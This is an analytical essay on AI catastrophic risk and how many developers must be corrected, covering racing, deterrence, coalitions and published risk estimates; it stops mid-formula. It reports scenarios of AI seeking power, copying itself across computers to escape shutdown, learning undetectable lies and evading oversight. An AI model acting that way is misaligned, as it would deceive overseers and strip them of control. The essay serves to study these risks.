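One side in the debate over AI risk argues that "one bad apple spoils the bunch". Each project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI at least as good as people at all mental work) risks producing a system with the wrong aims. If that risk is 5 per cent for each project, and the risks are independent, five projects have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one such system. A good system that arrived three months earlier might not help much, because people are easy to kill and a hostile system might gain control just by threatening a small number of them.

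Others argue that a single responsible developer could be enough to make the rest act responsibly. It might find a reliable method of alignment and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power, or show that a careful company can still compete. The other developers would then have no excuse for not following. On this view, having several projects can be an advantage. If each of five projects had an independent 40 per cent chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one found it would be 92 per cent.

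Both calculations could be right about the same five projects. The world would then probably get a solution but might also get a disaster, and the outcome would depend largely on whether the solution spread in time.

People who worry about a single reckless developer doubt that a leading company would share its alignment method, because doing so would give valuable secrets to its competitors. One sceptic put the chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe at 75 per cent for a shared solution to alignment, but only 30 per cent for convincing evidence of power-seeking and 20 per cent for a good example of responsible practice.

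Their more serious objection is that if a leader proves the usual way of training AI is dangerous and some companies carry on anyway, somebody has to stop them. That probably means a government deciding who may train which models. The defences that sceptics expect to work are mostly of this kind: destroying advanced computing hardware, controlling who can use it, or banning development by treaty. A pivotal act would be an extreme case, in which one project decided what everyone else could build. At its strongest, then, protection by the leaders means that the leaders take charge of correcting everyone. This carries the same danger of abuse as enforcement by a world authority, and perhaps more, since nobody else need have agreed to it.

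Defenders of the "good apple" view reply that strict regulation differs from putting all development under one project, because several companies can compete under the same rules. They also think a leader could use its own trustworthy AI to examine other companies' systems without revealing its secrets. One of them suggested that the good apple wins by a large margin at present capabilities and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. That seems a sensible compromise, but it means the advice to correct the leaders holds only for a limited period, and nobody knows when that period will end.

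### The danger of racing to stay ahead

The leaders can protect or influence everyone else only if they stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that trying to stay ahead would itself create much of the danger. They use "racing" to mean making decisions about advanced AI mainly with the aim of reaching AGI before others do.

Supporters of racing see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by competing, although both would do better if both held back. The table gives one actor's payoffs, and only their order matters.

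| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Actor holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Actor races | 4 | 2, or 1 after allowing for the added risks |

On the usual view, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, because it yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the 2 to 1 because of the risks that a race creates. Racing is still better than holding back against a rival who races, since 1 is more than 0, and they say they are unsure what an actor should do if its rival is certain to race. Their case depends on the rival not being certain to race, and they think each side can influence the other's choice through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. They also note that extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If that pushed the value of a mutual race below 0, holding back would be better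 even if the rival were sure to race.

Racing adds to the risk partly because it leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Racing also makes tests less useful, because a test that finds a danger is little help to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. And solving alignment would by itself remove only one of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider. The other four are someone using an obedient AGI to seize power, a frightened state starting a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse, and people gradually handing control to machines under competitive pressure.

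They doubt that the winner would gain as much as supporters of racing expect. A developer at capability level 16 might not be able to dominate one at level 15. It might need to reach level 30, and its rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. A leader that wanted to protect others would face the same problem, because it can't perform a pivotal act against a determined rival without a decisive advantage. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might convince China that its chance to act was running out, and so provoke the attack that the lead was meant to deter.

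These objections weaken the protection argument most. They hardly affect the head-start argument, because the leaders can also prevent the first failures by slowing down. Amodei's position is between the two arguments. He now wants the leaders to go more slowly but rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

### How a slowdown by the leaders looks from China

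If the leaders slow down, other countries may not see it as an example to follow. In his September essay, Amodei also asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepts that Chinese cooperation will eventually be needed while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

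Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), gave the commercial explanation that those who are ahead, and are finding it harder to stay there, want everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would itself slow down. Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run by six weeks counts slightly against that prediction.

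Qi's article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and China has an interest in opposing chip controls. But even if the suspicion is unfair, it is a problem for the influence argument, because Chinese developers are the ones the leaders most need to persuade. Some Americans have the opposite suspicion. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought the plan would benefit China, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the Treasury's objection that the United States can't pause because China won't.

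Salib thinks the United States must be ready to use threats to push China to accept a mutual deal. China would then slow down because of American pressure, whether or not American companies had set a good example.

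## Views between the two: correct enough actors, or correct the leaders first and use the time

If the leaders' precautions only postpone the first failure by some months, what everyone else does in those months matters. Some researchers want governments to use that time to prepare for less careful developers catching up. Others would build a coalition strong enough to deny outsiders chips and customers, or rely on the leading states to threaten each other. Each plan leaves some dangerous actors uncorrected, so its supporters have to explain what will stop those actors from doing harm.

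### Preparing before a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of why the leaders come first and others follow. In it, an AI model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training. The same spending yields better performance over time, because chips get cheaper and better methods need less computation. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

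A rise in f has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The "performance effect" is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first. Suppose the leader can only just afford some capability today, and the cost of that capability falls by two-thirds each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford it after about two years, and one with a thousandth after a little over six. But by the time the first of these followers can afford it, the leader's unchanged budget will buy ten times as much training as it does now.

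This supports the head-start argument while only a few large developers have a dangerous capability. That period lasts longer if the leaders' budgets grow faster than everyone else's, or if they keep their methods secret. It ends at once if a leader publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them. Followers can also catch up if performance reaches a point where further improvement is of little use.

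In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which the most advanced models show what bad actors will soon be able to do and society can prepare. Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage. Governments can follow the frontier by watching a few huge projects, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to develop. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, so that inspectors eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

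Toner would therefore use the buffer to strengthen defences. Governments could help operators of critical infrastructure improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Much of this doesn't require AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also urges adaptation, because controlling who has AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and because such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

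The buffer is long enough if defences are in place before the dangerous capability spreads. Suppose a leader's model becomes able to disable water utilities in month 0, and anyone can run an equally capable model from month 8. If the utilities start work at once on a defence that takes 5 months to install, they finish 3 months early. If the defence takes 14 months, they are exposed from month 8 to month 14, and one attacker may be enough to do serious damage. The table adds some variations.

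| Case | Work starts | Installation takes | Defence ready | Capability spreads | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick defence | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Quick defence, danger noticed in month 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Slow defence | 0 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Slow defence, danger forecast 6 months ahead | −6 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Slow defence, danger forecast 3 months ahead and spread delayed by 3 | −3 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

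Late notice is a realistic worry, since Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not find all of a model's dangerous capabilities straight away. The last two rows use Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer: better forecasts and modest delays to the spread of a capability. The example also has every utility finishing at the same time. In practice, a rich country might install the defence in 5 months and a poor one in 14, so the same buffer could protect only the rich one.

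Under this plan, nobody has to correct the followers, including those who want to do harm, because the defences are meant to make their attacks fail. Toner doesn't claim the plan will always work, since several threats might arrive at once, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

She also limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience adapting to dangerous tools, she says, but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that even if the leaders refused to deploy a model they couldn't control, more actors would still gain the ability to build one through the access effect.

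### A coalition that controls chips and markets

A coalition of states could try to lengthen that period, or to make the followers adopt the leaders' rules before they catch up. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. To qualify, a state would have to adopt minimum safety standards and show that it could enforce them. For example, it might require licences for three things:

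- developing and deploying models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training
- data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips

National regulators would normally inspect the companies, because states with leading developers wouldn't want an international body to learn their technical secrets. The international body could do the inspections for states that lacked the staff.

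Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs. There are precedents for this. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country doesn't meet international safety standards, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with non-members.

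Members might leave enforcement of the trade restrictions to others, so Trager and colleagues suggest making it a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with outsiders would then risk losing its certification and facing the restrictions itself.

The coalition could start small. Suppose the rules would cost an outside state 10 units, and access to each member's market is worth 4 to it. The state would stay out if the coalition had two members, because access would be worth only 8, but it would join if there were three, because access would be worth 12. Its own market would then make membership more attractive to the next state. But if one of the original three left, the newcomer's access to the other two would again be worth only 8, less than the rules cost it, so it would have a reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets could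 set off a cascade of this kind. Whether enough states have joined therefore depends more on the size of their markets than on the number of states.

The most difficult case is a large state that can do without the others. Trager and colleagues point out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, but their interests in regulating AI diverge more. A coalition missing either China or the United States would leave one of the strongest developers uncorrected, and the threat of lost trade might not persuade a country with such a large domestic market.

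The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence systems, on the grounds that agreement there would be slower and harder. The hope is that a shortage of chips will keep uncertified states' models weak and a shortage of customers will persuade those states to join. These pressures could work well on a company that wants to export, but they wouldn't restrain someone who has already downloaded a dangerous model and has nothing to sell.

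The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, but achieving a given capability takes fewer of them each year, as in Toner's comparison with uranium.

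### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Trade restrictions may not stop a superpower that expects to dominate the world by building superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the superpower's rivals would stop it in self-defence. They are defending "Superintelligence Strategy", which Hendrycks published earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

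The argument starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that made even nuclear retaliation useless. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use them, so they would try to disable the project first. They might begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to wreck a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

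Rivals would have to know when to act, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt they would. Counting chips and data centres misses better algorithms, as American officials discovered when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them with its R1 model in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. Spying could also raise tensions, since a spy checking on a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its secrets.

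Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China bought many chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might take this for a race to superintelligence and attack. It might also overlook a real race. Each side would know that the other could strike by mistake, which would give both a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They add that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also want states to agree on inspections. The first point is right, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter anyone, since a government that thinks its project is invisible has little reason to fear sabotage.

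A related objection is that nobody has said clearly enough what would trigger an attack. The main example of a trigger is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this leaves very little time to react. AI is also taking over research gradually, so a state could approach full automation without ever doing anything that clearly justified an attack. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are meant to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which is easier to monitor.

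Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. Small early attacks could also show a rival where the limit lies. The comparison is only partly convincing, because outsiders would be much less likely to notice a laboratory automating the last tenth of its research than a blackout.

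Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much. MIRI notes that the computer worm Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have, and that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who see deterrence as promising, also expect it to slow progress rather than stop it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. On their account, deterrence is mainly another way to buy time, as they hope that MAIM can hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states can check on each other more reliably.

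Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument by assuming that the United States leads and China is the state that threatens sabotage:

- 70 per cent that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless
- 60 per cent, if so, that China will carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months
- 60 per cent, if both of these hold, that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war

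Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. The first two alone give 42 per cent, so Delaney's figures imply a substantial chance, about 17 per cent, that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a major war.

MAIM also requires states to leave their AI projects open to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly ask states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of the RAND research institute recommend nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the American AI industry more resilient, so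 that an attack on it would achieve less. Their colleague Mazarr would combine resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, instead of threats of preventive war, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

If MAIM worked, the great powers could still build any system that their rivals didn't see as a bid for dominance, including carelessly built ones. MAIM also wouldn't restrain terrorists, since they have no large data centre to lose. To deal with them, "Superintelligence Strategy" adds nonproliferation, under which governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models' parameters against theft, and models would have safeguards against helping with attacks. This could weaken MAIM, because security that keeps out thieves may also keep out a rival's saboteurs.

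Toner is open to each of these measures as a way to gain time, but thinks it would be a mistake to rely on them for more than a couple of years. She says export controls might stop a country from assembling hundreds of thousands of the best chips, but can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

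## How published risk estimates count the actors

Small developers, such as someone with eight chips in a basement, hardly figure in published estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Many of the more detailed estimates are *decompositions*, in which the author splits the argument into premises, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. For example, if the chance of rain is 50 per cent and the chance that a roof will leak if it rains is 20 per cent, the chance that it rains and the roof leaks is 10 per cent.

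Anyone estimating AI risk usually has to judge whether people will stop dangerous AI in time, and that judgment depends on who they think must act. Someone who imagines one company repairing its own system will be more hopeful than someone who imagines every company and government in the world doing the same.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he worried about would beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand how power over people could help carry out those plans.

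| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Whose conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Anyone able to build one |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Builders in general |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Builders in general |
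| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and collectively cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | At least one deployer, possibly many |
| Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Everyone who might stop it |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | Nobody in particular |

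Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 per cent. He called the figure unstable because low and high guesses for the premises gave results from 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to over 10 per cent.

He does think the number of actors matters, and discusses it in a short section. Once some actors can build these systems, more will be able to over time, unless someone works to prevent it. If safety requires a certain amount of caution, the chance that at least one actor will fall short grows with the number of actors. That actor might be overconfident, care more about profit than about harm to others, or work in a country without the regulation and liability that restrain its competitors. Actors who spend less on safety may also improve their systems faster, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful AI.

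Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Responsible developers may tend to have more money and talent. Developers' successes and failures may also be correlated, because if one developer finds it easy to make a system safe, others probably will too.

He gave the trillion-dollar premise a probability of 65 per cent, partly because he expected the less responsible actors to use such systems despite the danger, and others to feel pressure to do the same or be left behind. Presumably he would have chosen a lower figure for a world with only two developers, both careful. But none of the six premises includes the number of actors as a variable, so a reader who expects chip controls to keep that number at five, or open-weight models to raise it to five thousand, has to guess how to adjust the estimate.

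The wording also covers two kinds of danger. "Some deployed systems" could all belong to one reckless developer. "Collectively" and "in aggregate" allow for many small failures that add up, and Carlsmith says they could cause a catastrophe even if no single system did. Including both makes sense for estimating total risk, but it is less useful for deciding whom to correct, because one remaining reckless developer may be tolerable when harm accumulates slowly but not when a single system can cause a catastrophe.

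### Who does the correcting in Carlsmith's account

Carlsmith devotes a chapter to correcting systems that seek power in unintended ways. In his easy example, a laboratory sees that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In his hard example, a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. The laboratory can handle the first case alone, but removing the copies in the second could require help from governments and companies in many countries.

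He expects "warning shots", in which people catch weaker systems misbehaving, but thinks relying on these warnings would be overoptimistic. Developers might fix the behaviour without fixing its cause. For example, a system penalised for lying may learn to tell only the lies its developers won't detect. More capable systems will also be better at avoiding detection, so there may be fewer warnings as the danger grows.

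His remaining reason is about the number of actors. He finds it plausible that nearly all reasonably responsible actors will eventually know that existing systems are prone to seek power, and that others will use them anyway. He compares this with climate change, where a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s and emissions continued. In such a world, "we" would have noticed the problem but not stopped it.

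He also describes how correction could spread after a frightening failure, through product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He points out that countries have held back from human cloning and cut their use of nuclear power. The main obstacle is that making a system safe may also make it more expensive or less capable, which would put careful actors at a disadvantage, including those trying to use safe AI to restrain unsafe AI.

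Carlsmith concludes that an adequate response will probably have to address at least one of the underlying causes: the difficulty of making systems safe, the incentives to deploy them anyway, and the number of actors in a position to take the risk. So he doesn't assume that somebody must persuade or coerce every developer. If a safe method were cheap and didn't reduce performance, even a developer with little interest in safety would have no strong reason to refuse it.

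### Soares expects one team to stop all the others

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached a far higher figure in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
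| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed unsafe systems take power from humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

When Soares tried the six-premise version, his quick guesses came to about 69 per cent.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about many things, including how fast AI will improve, but some of the gap between their risk estimates comes from what Soares thinks humanity would have to do. He writes of "Team Earth" as though humanity were a single player, but the task he gives it requires somebody to carry out a pivotal act of the kind Yudkowsky described, which means that one group has to stop everyone else.

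Other developers also limit how long the first team has to solve alignment. Soares expects the problem to be too hard to solve in the time between the first team having a sufficiently capable system and someone else deploying one, though he doesn't expect it to be harder than any technical problem people have faced before. In one of his scenarios, a government has obtained a copy of the first team's code and is already running it in a risky way, so the team decides that deploying its own unsafe system is the lesser evil. In this scenario, even a careful leader would fail because of what another actor had done.

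This makes the capability lag between the first developer and the next very important, but his three figures don't include it. Soares would presumably be less pessimistic if the lag were ten years rather than two months. He thinks lengthening it would take more worldwide coordination than our civilisation can manage.

Soares and Carlsmith also differ on what would count as a successful response to a warning. Soares describes the coronavirus as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and is sure the world won't respond by conclusively stopping gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. His standard for success is a halt everywhere. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but replied that if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he could readily imagine research bans and states threatening to bomb any country that built a large enough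 computing cluster. In that scenario, some governments would correct the others by force. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough to change minds, but thought an AI system was unlikely to be capable of that much harm and no more.

Soares also objects to the method. If an author is unsure about every premise and gives each 50 per cent, six premises yield less than 2 per cent and three yield 12.5 per cent, so the answer depends heavily on how finely the author divides the argument. As a check, he suggests listing what would have to go right for humanity to survive. His example requires 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. At 50, 75 and 60 per cent, these requirements give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive without meeting all three.

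Soares's worry applies especially to the number of actors. The single premise "every developer is corrected" requires a success with each developer, and an author who gives it one round figure may not notice this.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the argument for catastrophe to have two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four "survival stories", in each of which one of the premises is false.

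| Survival story | What happens | Whom it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | Every developer, but nature does the work |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI | Every country where such research could happen |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | The makers of every such system |
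| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that does have the goal of destroying humanity | Whoever watches each such system |

They consider a ban very demanding because they want it to protect humanity for thousands of years. The whole world would have to agree to it, although each developer stands to gain a great deal by continuing and bears only part of the risk. Nobody could later have a good enough reason to leave. If the ban covered only systems stronger than today's, people would argue about where the line was. A clearer rule might have to ban all machine learning, or even programming languages.

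Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade the world to act, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. They also mention how accidents such as Three Mile Island affected the building of nuclear reactors. They concede that no such lesson has lasted close to a thousand years. The nuclear example has another weakness, because the slump in American reactor building didn't stop France or China from building more.

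Under this definition of alignment, an indifferent AI would count as aligned, even without admirable values. But if a company built very intelligent systems that promptly left Earth without harming anyone, AI companies would go back to trying to build systems they could profit from. A harmless system from one developer therefore gives no protection against the next system, unless it also does something to stop that system.

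Oversight would have to catch every AI system planning to destroy humanity, perhaps with a kind of lie detector, and shut it down. Human overseers miss things, and off switches can fail. The authors imagine many systems in different places, under different methods of oversight, each posing a small risk. AI could help improve the safeguards, but they expect new capabilities to sometimes outpace safety, and think enough of these dangerous periods would eventually lead to disaster.

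The long time frame matters a great deal here. If the risk of failure were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 per cent over a thousand years but only 1 per cent over ten. Getting through the next decade would therefore require much less than perfect oversight, and a much less durable ban.

To reach an overall estimate, the authors compare the four stories to weighted coins tossed in turn. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. It is about 66 per cent if each story has a 10 per cent chance, and 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. Someone who puts most hope in alignment might give the stories chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent, in the order of the table, which makes the chance of destruction 21.6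 per cent. The authors argue that a reasonable person will find it hard to reach an estimate below about 5 per cent.

The estimate assigns a probability to each survival story rather than to each developer. Survival is a best-shot problem across the stories, since only one has to come true. A ban, alignment or oversight is each close to a weakest-link problem, since it has to cover practically every dangerous system. This method doesn't handle mixed outcomes well. Suppose a ban stops one developer, a second builds an aligned system, and a third builds a misaligned one that its overseers catch. Humanity survives, although no single measure worked for all three. Also, a reader who gives the ban a 20 per cent chance may be imagining an agreement among all countries, or only one between the United States and China.

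### Other AI systems, fragile institutions and angry workers

*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung 2025) describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Dung compares this to humans, none of whom has yet destroyed humanity because each person is too weak alone and a large group would find it hard to coordinate on such a goal. In that case, more actors would make the world safer, whereas Carlsmith expects them to make it less safe.

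Dung's own earlier argument for catastrophe had no step in which anyone defends against misaligned AI. He gave the number of possible builders as one reason to expect that somebody would build it, and then reasoned that if such a system could disempower humanity and tried to, it would succeed.

Dung argues that an author who lists ways to survive may forget some and so overestimate the risk, while one who lists ways to be destroyed may forget some and underestimate it. He would use both methods, treating the first result as an upper limit on the risk and the second as a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Carlsmith's revised figure of over 10 per cent, for instance, is inconsistent with the 6.25 per cent that comes from giving each survival story a 50 per cent chance, unless different definitions of catastrophe explain the gap.

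In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept AI systems that restrain one another as a fifth survival story. They also accept that their method gives an upper limit, though they doubt that the limit is far too high. They offer a simple model of why several systems might be safer than one. Suppose, for illustration, that any given superintelligent system has a 30 per cent chance of being aligned. If there is only one system, humanity has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30 per cent of them will be aligned, and if all the systems bargain peacefully, the aligned ones might secure about 30 per cent of the world's resources, enough for humanity to survive.

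The paper gives three reasons why this might fail. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, safety measures might make the aligned ones weaker, or it might be easy for a misaligned system to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. The last possibility is the weakest-link case again, and the model provides no way to estimate how likely it is.

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh discusses dangers that no single actor causes, and compares them to a financial crisis. Many connected banks gradually become more fragile until a shock brings them down together, and before then there may be no failure serious enough to prompt stricter rules. If AI weakens institutions in this way, correcting the most reckless developer won't remove the danger. Somebody has to monitor the whole system, much as central banks now test whether banks could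 withstand a shock.

She also doubts that governments would ban AI out of caution, because each new system adds very little risk and brings clear benefits. A government that considers one system at a time will keep approving them, even if their combined risk is far too high. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a government should take into account how each year of development makes the next harder to stop. They add that a European ban would have little effect because the United States and China would continue development. This example suggests that participation by the countries with the strongest developers matters most, which is a narrower requirement than the worldwide agreement they ask for elsewhere.

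Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, propose that workers who have lost their jobs to AI could help bring about a worldwide ban. They think labour movements could coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety researchers can. To keep the analysis simple, they treat the "AI safety community" as nearly a single agent that follows any strategy it is given. But their strategy might need some members of that community to speed up automation while others organise the backlash, and they admit that this could fail if it became public. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the unrest would spread as the strategy requires, because discontented workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy.

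### One premise read in three ways

Carlsmith gives a 40 per cent chance that, if AI systems begin to do enormous damage, the damage will grow until humanity is disempowered. Another author might describe the remaining 60 per cent as the chance that "we correct the problem" before that happens. "We" could mean the first developer to have the problem, that developer and most of the others, or every developer with a dangerous system.

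The table assumes that Carlsmith was thinking of the first developer. Purely for illustration, it also assumes a 70 per cent chance that most of the other developers are corrected if the first is, and a 50 per cent chance that all are corrected if most are. The last column keeps Carlsmith's other five figures and assumes that catastrophe follows whenever correction falls short of what the row requires.

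| What survival requires | Chance that it happens | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer is corrected | 60% | 5.1% |
| The first and most others are corrected | 42% | 7.4% |
| All are corrected | 21% | 10.1% |

The estimate doubles even though the assumed chance of correcting the first developer has not changed. If the 60 per cent was always meant as the chance that all developers would be corrected, it could stay the same, but the chance of correcting the first one would then have to be at least 60 per cent.

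Carlsmith's wording largely avoids this ambiguity, because his premise is about the outcome. His 40 per cent should already allow for the possibility that one developer refuses to stop, and that others contain it. But readers can't see how much weight he gave to either, so if a sixth company catches up with the leaders, they don't know whether to raise his figure by a little or a lot.

The table's last row also overstates the risk if the corrected developers and their governments can restrain the rest. Suppose they have an even chance of doing so when most but not all developers have been corrected. Humanity then avoids disaster in 31.5 per cent of cases instead of 21, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 10.1 to 8.8 per cent. Neither Carlsmith nor Soares separately estimates the chance of restraining the last few developers.

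## The chance that one uncorrected actor is enough

A small formula can give that chance a place of its own. It has four inputs:

- n is the number of actors able to build or run a dangerous system.
- u is the chance that any one of them stays uncorrected.
- h is the chance that an uncorrected actor starts a catastrophe, meaning something that would become catastrophic if nobody stopped it.
- f is the chance that defences fail to stop it. Defences include software repairs, vaccines, other AI systems and a government that shuts the project down.

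The chance that a particular actor causes a catastrophe is u × h × f. If the actors are independent of one another, and the defences succeed or fail separately each time, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − u·h·f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − u·h·f)ⁿ

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these inputs. Suppose u is 0.2 and h is 0.3, so that each actor has a 6 per cent chance of starting a catastrophe. With no defences (f = 1), P is about 27 per cent for 5 actors and 95 per cent for 50, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not at 12 actors. If defences stop nine attempts out of ten (f = 0.1), P is about 3 per cent for 5 actors and 26 per cent for 50, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not at 116.

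When P is small, it is roughly n × u × h × f, so halving any one input roughly halves the risk. Halving an input has less effect when P is large. With 50 actors and no defences, halving u only lowers P from 95 to 78 per cent, because at least one of the remaining careless actors is still likely to cause harm.

Rendall and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They call it "global Russian roulette" when several powers do this.

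### When actors or defences fail together

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there is one shared defence, such as a vaccine, that works either against everyone or against no one. The formula becomes:

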